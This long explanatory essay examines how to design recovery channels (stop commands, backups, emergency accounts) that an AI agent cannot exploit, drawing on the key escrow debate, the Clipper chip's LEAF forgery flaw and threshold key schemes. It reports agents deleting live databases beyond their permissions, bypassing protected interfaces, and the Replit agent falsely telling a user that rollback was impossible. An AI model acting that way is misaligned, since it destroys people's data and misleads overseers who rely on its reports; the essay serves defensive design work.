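# Recovery channels for AI safeguards that the AI itself cannot exploit

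## What is a recovery channel, and why is it a security problem?

A safeguard on an AI system is any mechanism that limits what the system can do, such as a permission check, a filter, a monitor or a shutdown command. Both safeguards and the systems they limit can fail, so the people in charge keep recovery channels, which are ways to stop the system, undo what it did, restore an earlier version or override a safeguard that has locked them out.

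A recovery channel is a security problem because it has to be powerful to be useful. If an account can lift every safeguard, so can anyone who has its password. Governments and security experts faced the same problem in their long dispute over exceptional access, a built-in way for an authorised third party to read encrypted data without the user's key. With AI, there is the added risk that the system people may need to correct could use the channel itself. This risk matters most in practice for AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that carry out tasks on their own by running code, changing files and calling other services.

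### A database, an agent and three ways back

A company might use an AI agent to maintain its customer database. The agent merges duplicate records, corrects addresses and changes the layout of the tables when the sales software requires it. It works through the night, and staff read its log in the morning. If something goes wrong, they have three ways to recover. A stop command ends the agent's running processes and revokes its access to the database. Nightly backups let staff restore the data from an earlier date. An emergency administrator account, which nobody normally uses, can change any setting in the company's systems, including the safeguards on the agent.

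None of these can replace the others. The stop command does not repair any damage, and restoring a backup does not stop an agent that is still running. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a paper on supervising AI agents, makes the same point about snapshots, cancellation windows and access revocation, and adds that cancelling an agent's action does not remove data that someone has already copied.

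Something close to this example happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car rental companies. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* gives the account of PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. The coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test version of the software when it hit a problem with a login credential. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the firm's hosting company. The volume held the live customer data. Nobody had asked for the deletion, which took nine seconds. The agent used an access token, a short string that proves permission to act, which it had found in an unrelated file.

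Crane reported that the backups were gone too. But Abdelwahab's account for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that the deletion made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen, and that Railway later recovered all the data. The data survived because Railway still held copies that the agent's command had not destroyed. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) puts the outage at 30 hours. In the meantime, Crane's team was rebuilding what it could from payment records, calendars and email.

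### Why safeguards need a way back

The plainest reason to plan for recovery is that models make mistakes. PocketOS had written explicit safety rules into its agent's configuration, and the agent broke them. In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives during a freeze that should have prevented any changes (Fortune, 2025). Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents did damage with no attacker involved, though Cyera is a security vendor and has an interest in a high count.

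Safeguards can also block legitimate activity by mistake. On 11 February 2026, Railway switched on a new automated rule against abusive accounts, after a dry run on its live systems had picked out the right targets. *Incident Report* (Over, 2026) describes how the rule then shut down legitimate customers' programs, including databases, across roughly 3% of the platform. Engineers noticed after 14 minutes and withdrew the rule nine minutes later, but service wasn't restored for the last customers until about four hours after the incident began. In the example company, a monitor could similarly mistake a large but legitimate clean-up of addresses for an attack and freeze the database, and somebody must be able to unfreeze it.

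People also lose the passwords and devices they use to prove who they are. Microsoft's guidance on emergency accounts lists ordinary ways for a whole organisation to lose administrative access. A phone network can fail so that nobody receives a login code, or the last administrator can leave. An organisation can also be locked out if every administrator needs approval before using the role, only active administrators can approve, and none is active.

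Some harm is discovered only later. Suppose the agent has been merging the records of customers who merely share a name, and a complaint reveals it after six weeks. The stop command can't undo those merges, and restoring the old backup would erase every genuine order placed since. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) found this effect in controlled tests on files and databases, where restoring a snapshot brought back the starting state but erased other people's later work. If the agent had also emailed records to the wrong customers, restoring a backup would not undo that.

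### Lockout and misuse

A recovery channel can fail through lockout or misuse. Lockout means that authorised people cannot use the channel when they need it. Misuse means that someone or something unauthorised uses it, or that an authorised person uses it wrongly. Measures against one tend to make the other more likely.

Suppose the company keeps the password of its emergency account on a card in a desk drawer. Whoever is on duty at night can use it, but so can a burglar or a visitor who photographs the card. Requiring signatures from five directors would make the account harder to misuse, but also harder for the night shift to use in an emergency. To illustrate with invented figures, let each director answer the phone at night with probability *p* = 0.8, and let a thief obtain any one director's signature with probability *q* = 0.05. If one particular director must sign, the chance of lockout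 is 20% and the chance of misuse is 5%. If *n* directors must all sign, lockout rises to 1 − *p*ⁿ and misuse falls to *q*ⁿ. With five directors, the chance of lockout is 67% and the chance of misuse is about one in three million. These formulas hold only if the directors act independently, which they may not, since one convincing forged message could fool all five.

Designers of ordinary login systems face the same choice. On the discussion site Reddit, a user who loses their password, login devices and backup codes permanently loses the account. IDPro, a professional body for identity management, says this may be the right design, depending on the threats the service faces. A helpdesk that can reset credentials lets such users back in, but attackers can exploit it too. Infosys (2026) describes how the hacking group Scattered Spider talked helpdesk staff into such resets.

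Microsoft prioritises avoiding lockout. It advises organisations to exempt emergency accounts from access rules that could block a login during the emergency the account exists for. This leaves the most powerful account with the fewest checks. To compensate, Microsoft recommends storing its credentials in separate fireproof safes, sending an alert at every use, reviewing afterwards whether the use was proper, and running a drill at least every 90 days. Alerts and drills are attractive because they reduce the risk of misuse or lockout without adding much to the other. But an alert helps only if someone can act on it in time, which is hard to do in nine seconds.

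### Restricting and releasing overrides

The trade-off is less severe for some emergency actions than for others. A restricting override, such as the company's stop command, only takes power away from the AI. A releasing override gives the AI power or lifts a safeguard, as when a staff member logs in with the emergency account to restore the agent's access, or switches off the filter that blocks bulk changes. If an intruder triggers the stop command, the company loses some hours of database maintenance, but if an intruder or the agent can use a releasing override, the safeguards no longer protect anything. It therefore makes sense to let many people stop the agent through a simple procedure and to let only a few release it.

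NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US standards institute's rules for logging in to government systems, also make it easier to cancel a login device than to regain an account. A user needs only one proof of identity, such as a password, to report a device lost or stolen. NIST reasons that leaving a compromised device valid usually does more harm than cancelling one by mistake. Regaining an account may involve long waits, and it always triggers a notice to the account's owner.

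Restriction can still cause harm. On 19 May 2026, an automated action at Google Cloud wrongly suspended Railway's account during what TechRadar describes as a sweep against abuse such as cryptocurrency mining. Khanduri and De Arkland (2026) write in *Incident Report* that Railway regained access to the account ten minutes after finding the cause. But its disks, computing and networking each needed separate recovery, and the outage lasted about eight hours. It also affected customers whose programs were running on other companies' machines. Stopping an agent that keeps a service running may do as much harm as the fault that prompted the stop, although stopping one that tidies a database does little.

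The company's three channels don't divide cleanly either. The emergency account can both restrict and release, which is an argument for splitting it. Restoring a backup normally repairs data, but an old backup might also restore a permissions list that gave the agent wider rights. Restarting the agent after a stop is a releasing override, so a company that makes stopping easy still has to decide who may restart the agent.

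### The trust boundary

Whether a channel is safe from the agent depends on what the agent can access. In security engineering, a trust boundary separates the components a safeguard relies on from those its designers assume may be hostile or faulty. Shostack + Friends' *Why do we call them trust boundaries?* finds the phrase in the 2003 edition of the textbook *Writing Secure Code*, but not the 2002 edition, and links it to the "trusted computing base", the part of a system that everything else depends on.

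In the example, the agent and every file it can edit belong outside the line. The stop command, the backup storage and the emergency account belong inside. Drawing this line is easy, but making the system's actual permissions match it is hard. According to heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, PocketOS had created the token involved only to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it could also delete live data. Railway's protections were also incomplete. Customers who deleted a volume on its website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the same command took effect immediately when sent through its programming interface, which agents tend to use. Another customer had run into this gap eleven days earlier, according to *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum. Railway has since extended the 48 hours to both routes.

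Recovery also should not depend on what the agent tells people. After the Replit deletion, the agent told its user, Jason Lemkin, that a rollback would be impossible. Vanlightly recounts in *Remediation* that Lemkin tried one anyway and got the data back. Had Lemkin believed the agent, he would not have used a recovery channel that worked. Vanlightly also describes how Google's Gemini CLI agent failed to create a folder, then destroyed a user's files by moving them one by one to the missing folder. The agent could not repair the damage because its record of where the files were no longer matched the disk. Vanlightly concludes that recovery should run through systems that do not depend on the agent.

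### An unusual adversary

Much of security design is meant to keep outsiders out, but the company's agent already has the access it needs for its work. It also acts so fast that a warning sent when the PocketOS deletion began would have reached a person only after it had finished. Because the agent can write code, it may get the same result with another command when staff block one. Abdelwahab's assurance to customers that an agent confined to Railway's predefined tools cannot "go rogue" holds only while the agent has no other route. By his own account, the PocketOS agent bypassed the protected routes and called an older interface directly.

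An agent can also persuade people, even by accident, as in the Replit case. A persuasive message may be enough to make someone open a releasing override or leave a working backup unused.

Finally, an agent may do harm without hostile aims. The one at PocketOS was trying to fix a login problem. Abdelwahab observes that people who notice a mistake stop and ask for help, whereas an agent tends to keep going and sometimes makes things worse. Threatening punishment and looking for ill intent work to some degree on human insiders but are of little use here. The agents in these cases did not set out to disable a recovery channel, but a cautious designer has to allow for one that does, and for a person who takes control of an agent's instructions and so gains its speed and access.

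### Keys, signatures and checkpoints

Defending a trust boundary depends heavily on cryptography. An encryption key is a value that a program uses to scramble and unscramble data. If a company encrypts its backups, a thief who copies them can't read them without the key, but neither can the company if it loses the key.

Some keys come in pairs, with a private key that the owner keeps secret and a public key that the owner may publish. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, and only the private key will decrypt it. The owner can also use the private key to compute a digital signature from a message, which anyone can check with the public key. If operators sign the stop command, the agent's machine can hold the public key and verify the command without being able to forge one. NIST's *Glossary* notes that a signature shows where a message came from and that nobody altered it, but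 does not protect against replay. Someone who had recorded last month's signed order to resume work could send it again, unless the order carried a date or a serial number.

In NIST's strict sense, a credential is a record that ties an identity to something its owner controls, such as a security key. Engineers also use the word for the password or token itself. A service often cannot identify who sent a valid token, and Railway's interface handled the agent's request as it would have handled one from a routine script.

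A checkpoint is a saved record of a system's state at one moment. For a database, it is a copy of the data. For an AI model, it is a copy of the numbers that training produced. Rollback means returning to a checkpoint. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines rollback to also include actions that compensate for effects that have already taken place, such as refunding a payment.

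This raises two questions for the company. First, can it put its stop command, backups and emergency account beyond the reach of a capable agent and still use them itself in the middle of the night? Second, how far do the lessons that security experts drew from key escrow apply to an AI agent? Key escrow is the practice of keeping a copy of a decryption key, or the means to rebuild it, with a third party.

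## Why did security experts reject key escrow?

Governments in the 1990s wanted a spare key to everybody's communications, available at any hour and usable without the owner's knowledge. The security experts who studied key escrow doubted that anyone could build such a system safely. They did not object to companies keeping spare keys to their own files, which many already did. The best-known attempt at government key escrow, the US Clipper chip, also had a flaw that let users keep the encryption and disable the escrow.

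### How the Clipper chip worked

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Escrowed Encryption Standard, a system that would encrypt calls and data but let the police read them with legal authority. Clipper was the version for telephones. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, recalls how the government used commercial pressure to promote it. US law then treated encryption products as munitions, so manufacturers needed a special licence to sell them abroad, but the government would let them export escrowed products freely. AT&T had already announced a device that encrypted phone calls without escrow. The government persuaded the company to use Clipper instead and agreed to buy a significant number of the devices.

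The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, designed the chip's secret cipher, Skipjack. The factory gave each chip a serial number and a permanent 80-bit unit key, and two federal agencies each held one part of that key in escrow. Either part was useless alone, because rebuilding the unit key *U* required combining both parts, *A* and *B*, bit by bit: *U* = *A* ⊕ *B*, where ⊕ gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match.

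A call then went as follows:

1. The two telephones agree on a session key, which serves for that call only.
2. The sender's chip encrypts a copy of the session key with its own unit key.
3. The chip puts this copy in a packet with its serial number and a checksum, a short number computed from other data that lets a receiver detect errors. It encrypts the whole packet with a "family key" that all the chips share. The result is the Law Enforcement Access Field, or LEAF.
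4. The sender's telephone transmits the LEAF with the encrypted call. The receiving chip will not decrypt anything until it has a LEAF with a valid checksum.

Police who had tapped the line would decrypt the LEAF with the family key and read the chip's serial number. They would show their authorisation to the two agencies and combine the parts they received into the unit key. The unit key would decrypt the session key, which would decrypt the call. Because the unit key never changed, it would also let the police decrypt every other call they had recorded from that chip.

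### The flaw in the escrow

In *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, Blaze (1994) found that only a 16-bit checksum stopped people from using the cipher without sending a genuine LEAF. Blaze was a researcher at AT&T, and the NSA had supplied him with prototype cards that put a version of the chip into a computer. The receiving chip does not have the sender's unit key, so it cannot check whether the LEAF contains the real session key. It can only check whether the checksum is valid for the call.

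A 16-bit number has 65,536 possible values, so a random string of the same length as a LEAF has a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. A user could generate random strings and test them on their own chip until one passed. This takes 65,536 tries on average, and the chance of success within that many tries is about 63%. Each try took 38 milliseconds on Blaze's equipment, so the average search would take about 42 minutes. The receiving chip would accept the forgery and decrypt normally, but the police would find a random serial number and a meaningless key.

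A 42-minute delay is impractical for a telephone call but may not matter for email or stored files. Blaze built a file-encryption program that ran the search in the background, and he calculated that 60 cards working together would need less than 45 seconds. Two people who both wanted to avoid the escrow did not have to forge a LEAF, because the receiver's chip could generate its own and the receiver could feed it straight back to the chip. These methods blocked the government's access without exposing anyone's messages.

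Each possible repair had a drawback. At the speed of Blaze's card, a 32-bit checksum would have lengthened the average search to about five years, but the LEAF had no room for the extra bits. Designers could have made room by leaving out 16 bits of the session key, but the police would then have had to guess those bits at every wiretap. The chip could instead have shut down after too many invalid LEAFs, but then anyone able to inject noise into the line could have disabled an honest user's telephone.

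NIST (1994) replied that the technology had met its basic objective of giving users very secure communications while still allowing lawful wiretaps, and stressed that private use was voluntary. That reassured law-abiding users, but it also meant that criminals could buy a different product. Besides Blaze's attack, Frankel and Yung reported others on Clipper and on several rival escrow designs in *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited*.

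Blaze wrote in 2011 that Clipper would probably have failed even without the flaw he discovered. The government would have had to protect a growing database of keys that foreign spies would want. Clipper also required special hardware when software was making encryption almost free. The flaw is still instructive because it arose in a control that the police relied on but that was on the wrong side of the trust boundary. The police took no part in the call, and their access depended on a chip held by the people they might want to monitor.

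### What governments asked for

A better design might have avoided Clipper's mistakes. In 1997 eleven cryptographers and computer scientists, including Blaze, examined the requirements that any design would have to meet. In their revised report, *The Risks Of "Key Recovery," "Key Escrow," And "Trusted Third-Party" Encryption*, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (1998) argued that much of the danger came from three government demands that ordinary users of encryption did not share.

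One reason was that key escrow allowed covert access, in which a key is recovered without its user's knowledge. A business has little reason to hide a recovery from the employee who uses the key, and hiding it removes a check, because that employee is the person most likely to notice a wrongful request.

Governments also wanted escrow everywhere, including on telephone calls. Users gain nothing from storing the key to a call, because if the key fails, the telephones can agree on a new one. Universal escrow would have required an enormous system. The report counted more than 800 encryption products worldwide and over 17,000 law enforcement agencies in the United States alone, and projected hundreds of billions of session keys by 2000.

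The remaining demand was for plaintext, the readable form of a message, at any hour and at short notice. US regulations at the time gave recovery agents two hours to answer a request. In that time, staff would have to confirm the identity of an officer they had never met, check the court order, find the right key and deliver it securely. Even the identity check was hard, since if officers proved who they were with cryptographic keys, a thief who stole one officer's key could use it to request many other keys.

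A company that only wants to recover its own archive avoids nearly all of this. It can keep a spare key in a bank safe deposit box, and the few people allowed to fetch it will probably know one another. Abelson and colleagues thought small systems like this were not difficult to build, but doubted that anyone could run a very large one without leaks. They also pointed out that the government's specifications dealt with making sure authorised people could get the keys, but offered no method for the harder problem of keeping everyone else out.

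The report gave reasons to expect failure at worldwide scale, but it did not prove that the task was impossible. It left policymakers to weigh the benefits to the police. Nobody ever built the system it described, so its forecast has never been tested directly.

### Keys that decrypt and keys that sign

Abelson and colleagues also distinguished between keys for confidentiality, which keep data secret, and keys for authentication, which prove who sent a message. If the owner of an encrypted archive loses the only decryption key, the data is gone, so a spare copy can make sense. A new key can fully replace a lost signing key. The owner cancels the old key and gets another with the same rights, and anyone can still check signatures made with the old one.

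A spare signing key also does harm that a spare decryption key does not, because whoever holds it can impersonate the owner. The owner can also deny having signed a contract, since someone else could have signed it. The report concluded that recovering lost signing keys was "simply never required", even for government surveillance. But people often used one key for both signing and decryption, so an escrow system that collected decryption keys would collect signing keys too.

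The company with the database agent could apply the same distinction. It needs a spare copy of the key to its encrypted backups, but not of the key that signs stop commands, as long as it has a secure way to tell the agent's machine to trust a new signing key.

### Forward secrecy and the 2015 report

The US government relaxed its export controls on encryption in 2000, and the push for escrow ended for a time. It resumed in 2014 and 2015, when James Comey, the FBI director, and David Cameron, the British prime minister, called for guaranteed access to encrypted messages and devices. Most of the earlier group, joined by new colleagues, concluded in *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) that mandatory access would do more damage than it would have done 20 years earlier.

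One reason was that companies were moving their encrypted services to forward secrecy, in which two devices negotiate a temporary key for each exchange and then delete it. A thief who breaks in can read only what passes between the break-in and its discovery. Companies were moving away from an older method, in which the sender encrypts each session key with the recipient's long-term public key, because anyone who steals the recipient's private key can read every message ever sent that way. Escrow is easy to add to the older method, because the sender can also encrypt the session key with an escrow agent's public key.

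Escrow undermines forward secrecy, because somebody must keep the means to decrypt old messages. Suppose an intruder goes unnoticed for 30 days and the police want to be able to read messages up to a year old. With forward secrecy, the intrusion exposes 30 days of messages. With escrow, it exposes up to 395 days of messages for every user whose messages the stolen key can open. The report found that all known methods of third-party escrow had this conflict with forward secrecy.

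Modern services had also merged the two kinds of key that the 1998 report recommended keeping separate. In authenticated encryption, one temporary key both hides a message and proves that nobody altered it. An agency that obtains this key can read the conversation and also forge messages in it. Using separate keys for the two functions would double the computation and give programmers more chances to make mistakes.

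This was part of a broader objection about complexity. Each new feature can interact with existing ones in unplanned ways, and hundreds of thousands of developers would have had to add and test this one. Outsiders would find it hard to test because the police would use it in secret. Expert review does not remove the problem either. The report cites a well-known protocol for proving identity that had been public for 17 years before a researcher found a flaw in it.

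Escrow would also concentrate valuable secrets in a few places. Attackers had recently stolen the personnel records of many US agencies from the one office that stored them. Chinese agents had broken into Google's database of surveillance targets, presumably to learn which of their own people the US was watching.

"Keys Under Doormats" suggested that jurisdiction might be the greatest obstacle. Better cryptography cannot resolve it. If a British firm's messaging app has users in China, it is unclear whether the firm must give the Chinese police access too. A single escrow agent for all countries would need the trust of governments that do not trust one another, while a separate agent for each country would increase the number of keys. Criminals could also buy software from countries outside the scheme.

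### Why speed rules out offline and split keys

Security engineers protect a very valuable key by keeping it on a device with no network connection or by splitting it among several holders. Abelson and colleagues judged in 2015 that the demand for rapid access made both methods impractical.

To use an offline key, somebody has to go to the safe, examine the request and decrypt the data. The delay adds protection by giving staff time to telephone the court or notice that an order looks odd. A two-hour limit leaves little time for these checks. If thousands of agencies send requests day and night, the key will also be out of the safe much of the time, and the practical solution is to connect it to a network.

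Splitting a key among several people raises the same problem as the example of the five directors, because recovery fails if any one of them doesn't respond in time. Suppose, using invented figures, that five people each hold an essential part, and that each has an 80% chance of responding within two hours and a 99% chance of responding within a week. All five parts would arrive within a week 95% of the time but within two hours only 33% of the time, so a two-hour deadline would usually cause a lockout. An operator could meet the deadline by replacing the people with computers that answer automatically, but one convincing forged request might then obtain all five parts. The 1998 report added that the system that assembles the parts becomes a new target, as does the complete key once it exists.

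How fast a recovery channel must work therefore affects its security as well as its convenience. Some protections are possible if the channel can take a day but not if it must work within two hours.

### What happened to real access systems

No country has run a key escrow system on the scale the experts feared, so the evidence comes from similar features, such as the wiretapping functions that telephone companies install for the police.

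The clearest case is Vodafone Greece, where unknown people wiretapped 100 senior members of the Greek government, including the prime minister, for ten months in 2004 and 2005. The wiretappers switched on interception software inside a telephone exchange made by Ericsson, according to a 2015 report by Abelson and colleagues. The software had arrived with an upgrade in 2003, but Vodafone had not bought this feature, so it did not have the auditing functions that went with it. The wiretaps were discovered only because some text messages did not reach their recipients.

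The case shows that outsiders can take over an access feature that its owner does not use. It does not show that they could have gone unnoticed in a system with proper auditing, and it involved no escrowed keys. Two other findings in the report suggest that the problem went beyond one careless company. When the NSA tested telephone switches that manufacturers had built to meet wiretapping rules, it found security problems in all of them. At Telecom Italia, insiders appear to have misused their access to arrange wiretaps on about 6,000 people between 1996 and 2006.

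In December 2015 Juniper, a maker of network equipment, announced that it had found unauthorised code in the software of its NetScreen firewalls, which encrypt traffic between offices. The software generated its secret random numbers with Dual EC, a method that relies on a published constant. Whoever chooses the constant can keep a matching secret number and use it to predict the generator's output after observing a little of it. Many cryptographers suspected that the NSA had kept such a number for the constant in the US standard. Juniper used a different constant, but in 2012 an intruder replaced it with another, which would have let anyone with the matching number decrypt the traffic.

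An intruder could thus take control of a potential backdoor by changing a single value, and Juniper missed the change for three years. But Dual EC was not a lawful-access system with warrants and auditors, and it is not publicly known whether anyone held the secret behind Juniper's original constant. Someone who can edit a firewall's source code can also do harm without Dual EC. Juniper also found a hidden password in the same software, and anyone who knew it could log in.

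A breach that came to light in 2024 bears more directly on lawful access. Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that US officials link to the Chinese government, had broken into several US telephone companies, which a 1994 law requires to be able to carry out wiretaps. In November 2024, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said the hackers had stolen call records and intercepted the communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers had also copied information about wiretap requests made under court orders. A foreign intelligence service can use such information to learn which of its agents the FBI has discovered.

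This confirms that hostile states value the records of a legally supervised access system and can reach them, but not that the wiretapping systems let the hackers in. The hackers also did not need those systems for everything they took, since an intruder in a network that carries unencrypted calls may be able to listen without them. In December 2024 CISA advised people at high risk, such as senior officials, to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging, in which only the sender's and receiver's devices hold the keys. The FBI had complained about the growth of this kind of service.

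### The governments' case

Governments and most of their critics agree that a court can authorise the police to search a house or open a parcel. Officials see no reason why encrypted data should be beyond the reach of any court order. Comey argued in 2014 that the FBI wanted to use "the front door, with clarity and transparency", under rules set by law, rather than a back door. He also argued that engineers who plan for access from the beginning will build something safer than a solution improvised after a crime.

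Critics sometimes underrate this position. Technology companies already guard extremely sensitive keys. Apple can read most iCloud data under the default settings, and many customers accept this risk, partly because Apple can then help them if they forget a password. Society also tolerates some risk from other police powers. If the police cannot get access by design, they may turn to hacking, which depends on unrepaired flaws.

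A committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, examined exceptional access in *Decrypting the Encryption Debate* (2018) and recommended neither for nor against it. The committee described a trade-off in which any such access weakens security to some degree and its absence hampers investigations to some degree. It proposed eight questions for judging a specific plan, including how well the plan would work at the necessary scale and speed and how it would affect everyone else's security. Officials could take some comfort from the committee's approach, because it weighed the benefits of exceptional access against its drawbacks and heard from respected researchers who had sketched designs for it.

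Critics reply that the comparison with a house fails because a search warrant opens one house, while a stolen escrow key may open the data of millions of people. Anyone with a stolen key can use it, even if the entrance is called a front door. Abelson and colleagues said they did not object to lawful surveillance orders, but that governments had never published requirements precise enough to test. The eight questions also put the burden on whoever proposes a plan, which is close to what these critics had asked for.

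Critics also dispute how much access the police have lost to encryption. In 1992 the FBI warned that within three years it might understand at most 40% of its wiretaps, but this did not happen. Blaze cites official US figures for 2010, when investigators met encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps and it never prevented them from getting the evidence. He thinks they can usually find the unencrypted text or the keys on a suspect's computer. However, these figures predate the spread of encrypted messaging and locked smartphones, and they leave out cases in which the police did not bother to seek a wiretap. The critics therefore make a stronger case that large, fast and covert access is risky than that the police can do without it.

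### Where the dispute stands in late 2026

The most important current case concerns Apple and the United Kingdom. Apple's optional iCloud setting, Advanced Data Protection, keeps the keys to most of a customer's data on the customer's own devices. In early 2025 the Washington Post reported that the British government had served Apple with a technical capability notice, which ordered it to be able to provide access to data protected this way anywhere in the world. Keenan and Basri (2026) explain in *The Ticker Tape* that such a notice obliges a company to maintain the ability to help when a warrant arrives, but does not itself authorise surveillance. The company may not reveal the notice without permission. Apple stopped offering the setting in the UK and took the matter to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears national security cases.

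In August 2025 the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that the UK had agreed to drop its demand for an iCloud backdoor, but in October the Financial Times reported a new order. *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) describes the new order as limited to British users. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026.

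On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that Apple had received a notice, according to *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026). The government had argued that even confirming this would harm national security. The tribunal did not rule on whether the notice is lawful. The three judges wrote that the parties were aiming for a full hearing in the first half of 2027 (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026).

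Apple and the government describe the same notice differently. A government spokesperson told Martin that Apple has helped the police for years and that the notice only requires it to "maintain the ability to do so". Apple states that it has "never built a backdoor or master key" and never will. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) points out that to maintain this ability for accounts with Advanced Data Protection, Apple would have to obtain keys it does not have. The customer controls the setting's recovery channel. Before switching the setting on, the customer must choose a trusted contact or store a recovery key, because Apple will not be able to help. This is close to the recovery by owners that the experts of 1998 considered feasible, and it does not help an investigator who wants covert access.

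Canada is debating a similar power. In October 2026 the Senate gave second reading to Bill C-22, which deals with police access to data, and sent it to a committee. The government argues that the bill does not require backdoors and that companies may refuse any demand that would create a "systemic vulnerability" (*Senate committee review of Canada's Bill C-22*, 2026). Geist (2026) observes in *Is Compromise on Encryption Possible?* that neither side accepts this as a compromise. The police say the encryption provisions add little to what they can already obtain, while nearly two dozen technology companies and industry groups say they put every user at risk. The bill was still before a Senate committee in mid-November, when large technology companies made a last attempt to have it rewritten (MobileSyrup, *Tech orgs push back on Canadian bill that weakens encryption*, 2026).

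In the United States, the pressure comes from the STOP CSAM Act, a bill against child sexual abuse material. Mullin (2026) warned on 4 December, in *Congress Could Put Encrypted Messaging at Risk in Next Week’s Defense Vote*, that Congress might pass it as part of the annual defence bill. Mullin writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights campaign group that regards the Act as a threat to everyone who uses encrypted messaging.

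## Which recovery designs have held up, and at what price?

Much of the danger in key escrow came from the demand for access that was universal, fast and covert. Engineers who give up one of these requirements can build safer recovery channels. Some of their designs have worked for decades, through real attacks and emergencies. Others have been reviewed but never used outside the laboratory, so the evidence for the designs below is uneven.

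### Splitting a key among several holders

A threshold scheme splits a secret among *n* holders so that any *k* of them can use it and fewer than *k* cannot. It would let the company with the emergency account avoid both trusting a single director and needing all five. Shamir (1979) showed how to build such a scheme for any group size and threshold. Two points determine a straight line and three determine a parabola, so a designer who wants any three of five people to recover a secret can encode it in a parabola and give each person one point on the curve.

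Suppose the secret is 6. The person setting up the scheme picks two more numbers at random, say 3 and 2, and writes *f*(*x*) = 6 + 3*x* + 2*x*². The secret is the value at *x* = 0. The five holders receive the values at 1 to 5, which are 11, 20, 33, 50 and 71. Any three holders can reconstruct the curve and recover the secret. Holders 1, 2 and 3 can compute *f*(0) = 3 × 11 − 3 × 20 + 33 = 6. Two holders cannot, because infinitely many parabolas pass through two points. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, so that every possible secret remains equally likely to someone with only two shares, however much computing power they have.

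The weak point is the people who hold the shares. Using invented figures again, suppose an attacker compromises each holder with probability 0.05, and each holder is unavailable in an emergency with probability 0.1. If the holders fail independently, misuse requires at least three compromised holders and lockout requires at least three unavailable ones:

P(misuse) = 10(0.05)³(0.95)² + 5(0.05)⁴(0.95) + (0.05)⁵ ≈ 0.0012

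P(lockout) = 10(0.1)³(0.9)² + 5(0.1)⁴(0.9) + (0.1)⁵ ≈ 0.0086

With a single holder, the figures would be 0.05 and 0.1. This measure makes both misuse and lockout much rarer, whereas most measures against misuse make lockout more likely.

If there is also a 2% chance that one flaw or one deception compromises every holder, perhaps because they all use the same software, the probability of misuse rises to 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0012 ≈ 0.021, about 18 times as high. The table gives the results for each possible threshold.

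| Holders needed, out of five | Lockout | Misuse if holders fail independently | Misuse with a 2% shared risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 22.6% | 24.2% |
| 2 | 0.05% | 2.3% | 4.2% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.12% | 2.1% |
| 4 | 8.1% | 0.003% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.00003% | 2.0% |

When the holders share a risk, raising the threshold from three to five hardly reduces misuse, but it raises lockout from under 1% to 41%. The company would do better to keep the threshold at three and choose holders who use different devices and check requests differently.

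In February 2025, thieves exploited a shared weakness of this kind to steal about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. Several employees had to approve each transfer from the wallet. They used separate signatures instead of shares of one key, but the same reasoning applies. The thieves, whom the FBI linked to North Korea, had altered the web page on which the employees reviewed transfers, so the employees approved the theft believing it was a routine payment.

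Lockouts also happen, even to experts. In November 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, a society of cryptographers, had to rerun its election because a trustee had lost his part of the key to the encrypted votes. Three trustees each held a part, and the system needed all three. The association said it would require only two of the three in future.

With Shamir's basic method, attackers can target the complete key once someone reassembles it. Later threshold schemes avoid this by having each holder use a share to compute part of a signature or decryption. Software then combines the parts without rebuilding the key.

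### Vaults for users' backups

Many people who lose a phone can prove who they are only with an account password and a short passcode. A six-digit passcode has only a million possible values, so a thief with a copy of the encrypted backup could try them all. Phone and messaging companies therefore store recovery keys in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that use keys under fixed rules without revealing them.

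iCloud Keychain, the service that stores Apple customers' passwords, is a good example. The customer's device encrypts the passwords with random keys and puts those keys in an escrow record, which a cluster of modules protects. To recover the passwords on a new device, the customer signs in and proves knowledge of the old device's passcode without sending the passcode to Apple. The modules check this proof, and if a majority agree, the cluster releases the record. Apple allows ten attempts. After several failures the customer has to telephone support to get more, and after the tenth the cluster destroys the record. Someone guessing a random six-digit passcode therefore has a 1 in 100,000 chance, although many people choose predictable passcodes, which makes the real odds worse.

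An attacker could get around a limit on guesses by changing the modules' software, or by restoring an old copy of the counter after nine failures. Apple has destroyed the administrator cards needed to change this software, and says that any attempt to alter it or to reach the cluster's private key makes the cluster delete the key. So neither a dishonest employee nor a court order can loosen the rules on a working cluster. But Apple also cannot repair a flaw in the cluster's software, and would presumably have to build a new cluster and move its customers there. A customer who forgets the passcode and has no other device left permanently loses the stored passwords.

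WhatsApp introduced a similar vault for chat backups in 2021. Users protect the backup with a password, and modules in several data centres limit the number of password guesses. Users can avoid relying on the vault by keeping a 64-digit key themselves. Cryptographers who analysed the protocol in 2023 confirmed that it strongly protects chats and passwords, but found that a corrupted server could, under some conditions, make more guesses than earlier analyses had suggested.

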